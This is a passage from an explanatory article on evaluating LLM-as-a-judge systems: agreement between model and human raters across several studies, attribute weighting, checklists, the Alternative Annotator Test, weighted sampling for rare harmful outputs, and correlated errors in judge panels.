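|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Cultural | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Health and finance | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| All (percentage agreement) | 70% | 69% | 70% | 61% |

Human annotators agreed with one another slightly more when they compared answers than when they scored them. Comparison increased GPT-4's agreement with the annotators much more, and on questions about health and finance, GPT-4 agreed with them almost as much as they agreed with one another. Most annotators also found comparison easier, since they didn't have to consider every aspect of an answer in detail.

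GPT-4's lenient scoring probably explains much of the difference. On the 20 Bengali questions, it gave five models a perfect average of 5 points (2 for acceptability, 2 for task quality and 1 for having no hallucinations). People gave the same five models averages from 2.05 to 4.35. Another model, Gemma 7B, averaged 0.40 from people and 4.25 from GPT-4. A judge that gives nearly everything full marks can't separate good answers from mediocre ones, but in a comparison it has to pick one answer or declare a tie.

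Forcing an LLM judge to choose between two answers doesn't necessarily make it prefer the one people prefer. When GPT-4 compared Bengali answers from five models, it did separate the models, but it ranked SamwaadLLM first, while people ranked it fifth. It also avoided ties, choosing a winner in 87% of the cases where people had found hallucinations in both answers, compared with 53% for people. GPT-4's own answers ranked an average of 1.4 places higher when it was the judge.

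Watts and colleagues also ranked the models in each language by the human verdicts and by GPT-4's, and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Here a pair is two models. A tau of 0.76 means that the two rankings put 88% of the pairs in the same order.

| Language | Rankings from comparisons | Rankings from scores |
|---|---|---|
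| Gujarati | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Marathi | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Malayalam | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Hindi | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Odia | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Kannada | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Tamil | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Telugu | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Punjabi | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Bengali | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Average | 0.76 | 0.65 |

GPT-4's rankings of the models matched people's rankings better with comparison than with direct assessment in eight languages. Direct assessment gave the better match in Telugu, and the two methods tied in Marathi. On single items, GPT-4's kappa with people was particularly low in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi for comparisons, and in Bengali and Odia for scores. In Marathi, GPT-4 and people often disagreed about which of two answers was better but still ranked the models similarly, because a ranking averages over many verdicts.

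*PARIKSHA* doesn't isolate the effect of the format. In direct assessment, raters scored three criteria separately. In the comparisons, GPT-4 was prompted to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, acceptability and detail together. Its kappa of 0.49 therefore measures agreement on a broader question than the 0.31 does, and it doesn't show that raters would agree better on linguistic acceptability if they compared two texts on that criterion alone.

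Many of the comparisons were also easy because they were between a usable answer and a very poor one. People scored Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B at or near zero in most of the languages. Comparison may not help when answers are harder for people to rank. On the health answers that Mukherjee and colleagues used in 2026, the judges' kappa with people for pairwise choices was only 0.128.

### Splitting one verdict into attributes

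Two raters may see the same properties in the same answers and still choose different winners because they weigh those properties differently. Cao and colleagues tried to separate what judges detect from how much it affects their choices. They collected 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 datasets and used 21 open models, released by 2026 and ranging from very small to very large, as judges. Each judge chose the better response in each pair and compared the responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity, harmfulness and length. An attribute is anything, good or bad, that one response can have more of than the other.

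In 11,524 of the pairs, at least a third of the judges chose the less popular response. On these pairs, two judges chose the same winner 49.8% of the time but gave the same answer about an attribute 84.3% of the time. The researchers call this a hidden consensus.

The selection of pairs almost entirely determines the first figure. If 7 of 21 judges are in the minority, 112 of the 210 possible pairs of judges agree, which is 53%. If 10 are in the minority, 100 agree, which is 48%. No set of judges could have scored much higher or lower. Over the whole collection, the difference is smaller, with 74.0% agreement on the winner and 88.2% on attributes.

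The second figure depends on a filter. Each judge compared the responses on every attribute twice, once in each order, and Cao and colleagues counted a comparison only if each judge had picked the same response both times. This left 18.7% of the comparisons on the pairs with disagreement. The judges chose an overall winner only once, so the filter could not remove their uncertain overall choices. The researchers also calculated agreement using a single comparison per attribute, leaving out the two smallest models, which usually picked whichever response came second. Attribute agreement was then 76.5%, no higher than the overall agreement of 76.7%.

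Asking twice and discarding answers that change is still a reasonable procedure. It shows that judges agree well about differences they all see clearly. But they often disagree about whether there is a difference. When the researchers counted "no clear difference" as a third answer, the average kappa was 0.43 for attributes and 0.49 for the overall choice.

Seven people showed a similar pattern on 21 pairs, with agreement among them at 57.6% overall and 92.8% on attributes. The researchers had chosen the pairs, and two or three attributes for each, to make the differences easy to inspect. The study measured agreement among people and among judges, but not how often a judge and a person agree about an attribute.

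### Why correctness looks worse than harmfulness

Agreement on individual attributes also varied widely around the average. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed 91.5% of the time on which response was more harmful, but only 66.0% on which had the more correct final answer. This seems to contradict the earlier evidence that judges agree best on what they can check.

The difference arises mainly because these figures cover only cases where the judges chose different winners. Correctness usually decides which response wins, so two judges who chose different winners probably disagreed about it. But in most pairs neither response is harmful, and judges can choose different winners for reasons unrelated to harm. The next table shows how much this restriction matters. It leaves out the two smallest models, so its figures differ slightly from those above.

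| Attribute | Agreement, all pairs | Agreement, different winners | Comparisons counted, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 96.5% | 96.2% | 56% |
| Harmfulness | 94.6% | 94.0% | 6% |
| Specificity | 94.3% | 92.2% | 52% |
| Final-answer correctness | 91.4% | 66.4% | 22% |
| Fluency | 86.1% | 73.7% | 21% |
| Factual accuracy | 85.2% | 64.3% | 25% |
| Clarity | 85.0% | 71.9% | 41% |
| Readability | 76.0% | 71.2% | 37% |

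Across all pairs, agreement is much higher on final-answer correctness than on fluency, clarity or readability, in line with the results for task quality. Agreement on factual accuracy is no higher than on clarity, perhaps because the LLM judges had to rely on information from their training.

The harmfulness figure comes from the 6% of comparisons in which both judges clearly saw one response as more harmful. It shows that judges can usually tell which response is worse when the difference is plain, but it is weak evidence of how they handle borderline cases, because the filter removed most of them.

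Rare attributes like harmfulness don't inflate the overall average, because it pools all the counted comparisons and they contribute few. Agreement between judges that picked different winners is 86% when pooled but would be about 84% if every attribute counted equally, so the common attributes raise the average. Verbosity, level of detail, specificity and breadth all have high agreement and many counted comparisons. They also overlap heavily, since a longer response usually has more of each. Part of the hidden consensus is that judges can tell which response is longer and more detailed.

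### Different weights

If two judges agree on the attributes, they can still choose different winners by giving the attributes different weights. Cao and colleagues estimated each judge's weights with the formula

P(A wins) = σ(b + Σ w_k d_k)

where d_k is 1 if response A has more of attribute k, −1 if B has more and 0 if there is no clear difference. The weight w_k expresses how much the attribute counts, b is a constant, and σ turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose two judges agree that A is clearer and B more complete. If the first judge's weights are 2 for clarity and 1 for completeness, the sum is 2 − 1 = 1, and it chooses A with a probability of 73%. If the second judge's weights are the other way round, the sum is −1, and it chooses A with a probability of 27%.

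In one similar pair from the collection, two responses described a home workout, and 19 judges split 8 to 11 over which was better. All 19 found the second response more specific, and all 18 that gave a stable answer on insight found the first more insightful.

Each judge's estimated weights were stable, with a reliability of at least 0.91 between two halves of the data, but the average correlation between two judges' weights was 0.61. Gemma 4 31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and Gemma 3 27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

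Different weights are only part of the explanation, because judges also give different answers about attributes. The formula predicted judges' choices correctly 82.2% of the time. Accuracy fell to 79.9% when the researchers replaced each judge's weights with those of Qwen3.5-27B, and to 73.9% when they replaced the judge's answers about attributes instead. They warn that the two replacements differ in size, so the figures don't measure how much each factor contributes.

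Judging attributes separately lets a developer control their weights, whereas a written rubric usually leaves the judge to decide what to do when criteria conflict. Cao and colleagues kept the judges' answers about attributes fixed and learned new weights from labeled examples in each dataset. Average agreement with the labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. With the same six attributes, this method beat a written rubric by 1.8 to 2.8 percentage points for three of four judges and did about equally well for the fourth.

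The best weights depend on whose preferences the judge should follow. In one dataset, the more verbose response was preferred 79% of the time, and in another only 27% of the time. A judge with weights from the first dataset would probably do badly on the second, even if it compared the lengths perfectly.

### Checklists and their base rates

Checklists split a judgment further, into items that a text either meets or doesn't. French medical schools use them to examine students, who interview an actor playing a patient while an examiner ticks off what the students ask and do. Bonzi, Bourgeade and colleagues (2026), in *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System*, had GPT-4o-mini fill in the checklists for 67 recorded practice interviews and compared its scores with those of the human examiners, who were also students.

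The ICC was 0.41 over all the interviews and 0.85 for interviews with a patient in which the student had no document, such as an X-ray, to analyze. One likely reason is that the judge worked from a transcript, which leaves out things an examiner in the room can see. The paper doesn't report how many of the 67 interviews were of this simpler kind. The ICC also compares total scores, so a judge that wrongly ticks one item and misses another still gets the right total.

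The same judge rated dialogues for naturalness, fluency and coherence, and two people rated each of 12 dialogues for comparison. The ICC between people was 0.13 for naturalness and slightly below zero for the other two. The judge's correlation with the average human score was 0.08 for naturalness, 0.46 for fluency and 0.76 for coherence. The coherence figure is weak evidence of agreement, because the people didn't agree with each other on coherence and the rank correlation was only 0.45. With 12 dialogues, one or two unusual ones could explain the gap between the two coherence correlations.

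Bonzi and colleagues conclude that the judge is more reliable on checklists than on linguistic quality, though they call the results preliminary. They are probably right, but the two tests used different dialogues and raters, so the checklist may not be the only reason for the difference.

Pass-or-fail questions can also make agreement look much better than it is. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026) had twelve people and three LLM judges (GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast) mark 24 explanations of computer program failures as pass or fail on four criteria. The table averages the three LLM judges. Kappa is calculated from the published shares.

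| Criterion | Judge and person match | Passed by people | Passed by judges | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the problem | 86.2% | 91.0% | 92.5% | 0.09 |
| Explains the chain of causes clearly | 74.3% | 78.1% | 93.4% | 0.00 |
| Tells the developer what to do | 87.5% | 90.3% | 95.6% | 0.06 |
| Is brief | 57.9% | 58.3% | 90.3% | 0.03 |

All four kappas are close to zero, and on every criterion a judge that passed every explanation would have matched people slightly more often than these judges did. The kappas therefore don't support Porbeck and colleagues' conclusions that judges are a reliable substitute for people on the first three criteria, and that agreement drops on brevity because it is more subjective. The judges matched people less often on brevity mainly because people failed more explanations on that criterion.

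The judges may still be able to recognize a bad explanation, but this sample couldn't have shown it. The published figures imply that on the first three criteria, most people passed every one of the 24 explanations, so there was no clear failure to detect. People never agreed unanimously on brevity, the fourth criterion, and they rated it the hardest to judge.

Pass-or-fail results are much easier to interpret when passes and failures are more evenly mixed, as they were for the voice assistants in *MSI-Bench*. The judge in that study agreed with people slightly less often than the judges of program failures did on identifying the problem, but its kappa was 0.63.

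### Clarity as four questions

A vague criterion can become a checklist if its author decides which signs of it to look for. Suppose a rubric for short public notices replaces "How clear is the text, from 1 to 5?" with these questions:

1. Does the text explain every abbreviation and technical term?
2. Is it certain what each "it", "this" or "they" refers to?
3. Does every sentence have 25 words or fewer?
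4. Does the first sentence give the main news?

The library summary from the earlier example passes all four. A second version fails three of them:

> Repairs to the HSL roof start on 3 June. Because the work affects public areas, the HSL will be closed until 17 June, and visitors should go to the town hall.

It doesn't explain "HSL" or "envelope", the second "they" should mean the books but could mean the works or the public, and the first sentence leaves out that the library will close. Only the sentence length is fine.

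If two raters gave this text a 2 and a 3 for clarity, nobody could tell from the scores what they disagreed about. If they answered the checklist questions instead, they could compare answers and find the word they disagree about. A developer could also see which fault a model makes most often. A short program can count the words per sentence more reliably than any judge.

Now take the version that no native speaker would write:

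> The Hill Street library will be closed from 3 June until 17 June for roof repairs. You can return books at the town hall.

This passes all four questions too, although it is obviously less clear than the original summary. A reader might wonder whether to take the books into the town hall or leave them beside it. The checklist misses the problem because none of its questions is about odd or ambiguous phrasing. Its author could add "Is any phrase awkward or ambiguous?", but that would bring back a kind of judgment on which raters disagree. A narrower question about misused prepositions would catch this sentence but miss other kinds of awkward phrasing.

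Adding up the answers also gives each question the same weight, so a 26-word sentence lowers the score as much as a missing explanation that leaves the reader lost. Competent models rarely break any of these rules, so nearly every text would pass, which would again produce high percentage agreement and an unstable kappa.

Porbeck and colleagues went further and replaced the judge with a formula for one criterion, readability. They calculated each explanation's Flesch-Kincaid grade from sentence length and syllables per word, and passed any explanation with a grade of 12 or lower. This removes all disagreement between raters, but shuffling the words within each sentence would leave the grade unchanged.

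They also tested whether better explanations helped a model repair the faulty program. Readability and brevity were less closely associated with successful repairs than the three criteria about causes and next steps. The readability formula may not have captured what makes an explanation readable, or readability may matter less when the reader is another model.

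## Testing a judge on one criterion before relying on it

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposed a pass-or-fail statistical test for whether a judge may replace human annotators. The judge's kappa with people isn't enough to decide this on its own. A judge passes the test if it matches the rest of a human panel about as well as the panel's own members do. The result can differ between criteria, so a developer needs to run the test on each one separately.

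### Leaving out one annotator at a time

At least three people and the judge score the same random sample of texts. The researcher then repeats these steps for each annotator:

1. Set this annotator's scores aside.
2. For each text, measure how closely the judge matches the remaining annotators, and how closely this annotator matches them. For labels, the measure is the share of remaining annotators who gave the same label. For numerical scores, it is the root mean squared difference.
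3. Calculate the share of texts on which the judge came at least as close as the annotator (ρᶠ) and the share on which the annotator came at least as close as the judge (ρʰ). Ties count toward both.
4. Test whether ρᶠ is greater than ρʰ − ε, where ε is an allowance for the judge's lower cost.

Suppose annotators A, B and C give a text 2, 2 and 1 for linguistic acceptability, and the judge gives it a 2. If we compare the judge and C against A and B, the judge matches both and C matches neither, so the judge is closer. If we instead compare the judge and A against B and C, each matches B but not C, so they tie.

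The allowance lets a judge pass even if it is somewhat worse than a person. Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers, because experts cost the most to replace. With ε at 0.2, the annotator may come closer than the judge on up to 20 more texts in every 100 than the other way round. The test statistic is

t = (d̄ − ε) / (s / √n)

where d̄ is ρʰ − ρᶠ, s is the standard deviation of the differences on single texts, and n is the number of texts. The table gives invented results for 100 texts.

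| Annotator set aside | Judge closer | Annotator closer | Tied | d̄ | p-value, ε = 0.2 | p-value, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 20 | 65 | 0.05 | 0.006 | 0.20 |
| B | 12 | 22 | 66 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| C | 18 | 16 | 66 | −0.02 | below 0.001 | 0.02 |

Running three tests raises the chance of a false win, so the researchers apply a standard correction (the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure). Here, two wins count if the second-smallest p-value is at most 0.018. With ε at 0.2, the judge therefore wins against A and C but not against B. These two wins are enough to pass, because the judge needs to win against at least half of the annotators.

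With ε at 0.1, the same judge beats none of the annotators. It would need about 600 texts with the same proportions to pass. The value of ε can decide the result, so researchers should choose it before they see the scores.

### Results by dataset and criterion

Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. These are the results on the eight text datasets, with no scored examples in the prompt:

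| Dataset | What the raters did | ε | Judges that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | Scored news summaries on four criteria | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
| MT-Bench | Compared two chatbot conversations | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
| LGBTeen | Assessed emotional support for queer teenagers | 0.2 | 2 of 6 |
| 10k Prompts | Rated the quality of prompts | 0.15 | 2 of 6 |
| WAX | Identified how two words are related | 0.1 | 2 of 6 |
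| Framing | Answered yes-or-no questions about climate articles | 0.15 | 5 of 6 |
| CEBaB-A | Labeled the sentiment toward aspects of a restaurant | 0.1 | 5 of 6 |
| CEBaB-S | Inferred a restaurant review's star rating | 0.1 | 6 of 6 |

The judges did best where the evidence was in the text, as with the sentiment of a review. Results also varied between criteria within a dataset. On LGBTeen, every judge did well on sensitivity, but all failed on four of the other nine criteria, which often required emotional intelligence or an understanding of the context.

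On SummEval, when the researchers tested each criterion separately, most judges passed on coherence and relevance but failed on consistency and fluency. The failure on consistency is surprising, because judges can check it against the article. One explanation is that the experts' scores, by Narayanan's figures, were much more reliable on consistency and fluency than on coherence and relevance. A judge can pass more easily when the annotators' scores are less reliable, because it only has to do about as well as one of them. So a judge that passes on coherence and fails on consistency isn't necessarily better at judging coherence.

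Calderon and colleagues recommend comparing judges by their average ρᶠ over all annotators, which usually ranks judges much as accuracy or correlation does. On SummEval, however, Mistral 7B had the highest average (0.62) but a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts, while GPT-4o had an average of 0.48 and a correlation of 0.54. The researchers attribute this partly to imbalanced scores, which favor a judge that usually gives the most common score.

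With four scored examples added to the prompt, GPT-4o-mini went from beating none of the SummEval annotators to beating 77% of them on average, in repeated samples of 100 items. The model probably learned from the examples how generously the experts scored.

### How many labels, and from how many people

With ε at 0.2, the best judge for each dataset usually began to pass with fewer than 100 texts, and in half of the cases with fewer than 50. With ε at 0.1, it typically needed 100 to 150 texts, and on LGBTeen, MT-Bench and SummEval it did not pass with any number of texts. A first test with three annotators and 100 texts takes 300 human labels per criterion.

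Those labels are less useful to the test if they come from many people. If 60 crowdworkers score five texts each, every text can still have three labels, but the test would have to compare the judge with each of the 60 people on only five texts. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test to such sparse data. It draws three human labels for each text and replaces one at random with the judge's. It then compares Krippendorff's alpha for the mixed panels with alpha for the human ones. It repeats this on many random resamples of the texts, and the judge passes if alpha falls by no more than the allowance in at least about 95% of them.

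For panels of three, the recommended allowance is

ε = 0.1 × (1 − α_human)

The judge has to meet a stricter standard where people agree well. If people reach an alpha of 0.60, the acceptable drop from replacing one of them with the judge is 0.04, but if they reach 0.90, it is only 0.01.

Omar and colleagues ran simulations in which they knew whether the judge was more accurate than the annotators. With 100 texts, 88% of the better judges passed the test, and with 200 texts, 98% did. Fewer than 5% of the worse judges passed. These rates hardly changed when each annotator labeled only one text instead of all of them. Sparse overlap between annotators need not lead to wrong decisions, as long as every text has at least three labels and the test doesn't depend on who gave them.

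If the budget allows more labels, adding texts is usually better than adding annotators. In the simulations, panels of more than three annotators brought only modest gains. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a similar result by Dorner and Hardt for large budgets, though that result depends on particular assumptions about pairwise comparisons.

Newer judges still often failed on real data. Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset with the default prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each combination. On SummEval, replacing one person's scores with Gemini 3.1 Pro's raised alpha from 0.60 to 0.65, while using GPT-5.6 Terra's lowered it to 0.54.

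Safety was no easier to judge. With the default prompt, no judge passed the test on Measuring-Hate-Speech, and 10 of 11 judges lowered the already weak agreement on the DICES conversations, where the human annotators' alpha was 0.20.

A pass means little when human annotators barely agree with each other. In the simulations, a judge that labeled texts at random could pass when human alpha was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. The two annotators who rated the naturalness of online discussions had an alpha of 0.00. A developer whose annotators agree this little needs a better rubric or better-trained annotators before testing any judge. A pass also applies only to the kind of people on the panel, as Narayanan's two SummEval panels showed.

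### Finding enough rare cases

The original test can pass a judge that misses every instance of a rare label. Suppose 10 of 100 texts are harmful, all three annotators flag exactly those 10, and the judge flags nothing. Each annotator is closer than the judge to the other annotators on 10 texts and ties with it on the other 90, so d̄ is 0.10. With ε at 0.2, the judge passes comfortably. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified test for imbalanced labels. The judge would also fail the later test, because replacing one annotator with it would lower alpha from 1 to about 0.47.

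A better statistic can't make up for having too few harmful texts, though. If 1% of texts are harmful, a random sample of 300 contains about three. To estimate the share of harmful texts that a judge catches to within about 11 percentage points, a researcher needs around 50 harmful texts, which would take a random sample of about 5,000.

The usual solution is to include extra texts that are likely to be harmful in the sample, then weight the results to match the full collection. Suppose a judge flags 200 of 10,000 chatbot answers. People label 100 of the flagged answers and 200 of the 9,800 others, and find 60 harmful answers in the first sample and two in the second. Each flagged answer in the sample stands for two answers in the collection, and each unflagged one stands for 49.

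| | Enriched sample, unweighted | Weighted to all 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers that the judge flagged | 60 | 120 |
| Harmful answers that the judge missed | 2 | 98 |
| Share of harmful answers caught (recall) | 97% | 55% |
| Percentage agreement | 86% | 98% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.65 | 0.57 |

The judge seems to catch nearly all of the harmful answers when the weights are left out, but with the weights applied it misses almost half of them. Precision, the share of flags that are right, is 60% either way, because all the flagged answers have the same weight.

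The weighted recall is still very uncertain because it depends on the two harmful answers people found in the unflagged group. A 95% confidence interval for the share of harmful answers in that group runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%, so the judge's recall could be between roughly 26% and 91%. A researcher can narrow this range by labeling more unflagged answers, particularly ones that another judge or a list of keywords picks out. Those answers need their own weights, and the researcher must also sample some that neither method picks out, since both may miss the same kind of harm.

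*LLMs as Oracles* (2026) classified the role users gave a chatbot when they asked it personal questions. A judge agreed with one annotator on 75% of an enriched sample, but weighting raised the agreement to 89% because none of the roles applied to most of the prompts. Weighting can also change comparisons between systems. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), people labeled seven images for each combination of experimental condition and judge score. Leaving out the weights would have distorted the estimate of the judge's bias in one condition by more than 0.38 points.

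### MagicSchool's 21 evaluators

Rare failures also cause trouble after a company starts using a judge. MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, uses LLM judges to look for failures in its products' output. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 of these judges, each of which gives a pass or fail on one kind of failure. They cover critical failures such as mishandled safety crises, as well as tone, teaching value and output structure. False alarms had overwhelmed the analysts who reviewed the flags. When a second LLM re-examined about 140,000 flagged failures from a six-month period, it did not confirm 94% of them.

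The team made three changes:

- **Repeated judging:** for most evaluators, the same model judges a response three to five times, and the response fails only if every run fails it.
- **Choice of model:** the team picked a model for each evaluator. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was often best on tone and writing, and GPT-5.4 on structure and mathematics.
- **Softer rubrics:** many rubrics now require a failure to be unambiguous or to dominate the response. Others replace a list of separate triggers with an overall judgment.

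On 2,482 synthetic test cases, flags fell from 4,002 to 88, while confirmed failures among them rose from 24 to 43, so precision rose from 0.6% to 48.9%. The evaluator for shallow answers changed most, from flagging 55% of the cases to 0.12%. The team also wrote 570 cases with obvious, severe failures, and each evaluator caught all the cases written for it.

Most of the confirmed failures were structural. Rohlfs and colleagues report that 16 flags for malformed responses and 14 for cut-off ones were correct, as were about half of the 10 for mathematical errors. They describe the 20 flags for incomplete answers as false alarms in one place and as real failures in another, but only the first description fits their total of 43 confirmed failures. That leaves about eight confirmed failures among the 28 flags from the other evaluators, including those for safety and teaching value. The four tone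 evaluators flagged nothing, so these cases provide no estimate of their precision. The overall precision of 49% therefore mainly reflects flags for broken output, some of which an ordinary program could detect.

The size of the improvement is also uncertain. The team checked the new flags entirely by hand but the old ones partly with fixed rules, which may have dismissed some real failures. It also chose the final settings using the same 2,482 cases it reports results for, so the settings may do worse on new cases. Because each evaluator combined several changes, the results don't show which change helped most.

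The synthetic tests don't measure recall on real failures. The team made all the severe cases unambiguous and dropped borderline ones. Some evaluators had only 12 severe cases, so catching all of them is compatible with a true rate as low as 73.5%. Requiring every run to flag a failure also makes misses more likely. If a judge recognized a borderline failure 90% of the time and its runs were independent, three runs would all catch it 73% of the time, and five runs 59%. Runs of the same model tend to agree, so the real loss is probably smaller, but it can't be measured with severe cases.

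MagicSchool accepts this risk because these evaluators guide product decisions, while a separate system screens conversations in real time. The team made sure that Critical evaluators kept catching all their severe cases. But to estimate what they miss in real use, it would need people to label a sample of the responses that pass.

A judge also needs a new comparison with human annotators after its rubric is rewritten. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics without using human labels made five judges agree more with each other, but not with people.

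### Judges that make the same mistakes

A developer whose judge fails the test may try a panel of different models instead. In August 2026, Amazon Science's *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* warned that ten judges' votes may provide far less evidence than ten independent votes, because judges can misread a rubric in the same way or inherit the same errors from shared examples. It proposed accounting for these correlations when combining votes.

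Suppose judge A is right 80% of the time, while judges B and C are right 70% of the time and always give the same answer. A majority vote always follows B and C, so it is right only 70% of the time. Giving more accurate judges more weight doesn't help if the weights assume independent errors. The standard weight for a judge with accuracy p is log(p / (1 − p)), which is 1.39 for A and 0.85 each for B and C. B and C have a combined weight of 1.69, so they still outvote A. If they share a single weight of 0.85, A decides and the panel is right 80% of the time.

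Correlations can be more complicated than this. Balasubramanian, in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, gives an example in which two judges tend to agree when the correct label is 0 and disagree when it is 1. Whether they agree is then evidence in itself, which no weighted count of their votes can use. The proposed method adds a term for each pair of judges:

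log-odds of label 1 = b + Σ wᵢJᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼJᵢJⱼ

Jᵢ is judge i's vote (0 or 1), wᵢ is its weight, cᵢⱼ adjusts for judges i and j both voting 1, and b is a constant. The paper proves that in some cases, as the number of judges grows, the error rate of a method that assumes independence stays fixed while the ideal method's error rate approaches zero.

Such weighting can stop a group of similar models from outvoting a better one and make a panel less overconfident, but it can't recover a correct answer when none of the votes contains evidence for it. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median of three LLM judges repeated 82 of the 84 confident errors made by Jev, a different kind of judging model. Changing the weights can't correct an error when all four judges give the same wrong score.

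*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that established ways of combining votes closed at most 11% of the gap between real panels and independent judges, even with access to the correct answers. The usual formula for the number of independent votes that k judges are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where r is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges are worth two votes if r is about 0.44. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.3.

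*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google also recommends comparing scores from at least two models, partly to notice without immediate human review when evaluation quality declines. This can reveal a problem with one model, but not a mistake they all make. On linguistic acceptability, where five judges together still fell short of one person, a developer would need human labels to find the shared errors and to check whether any new weights had reduced them.
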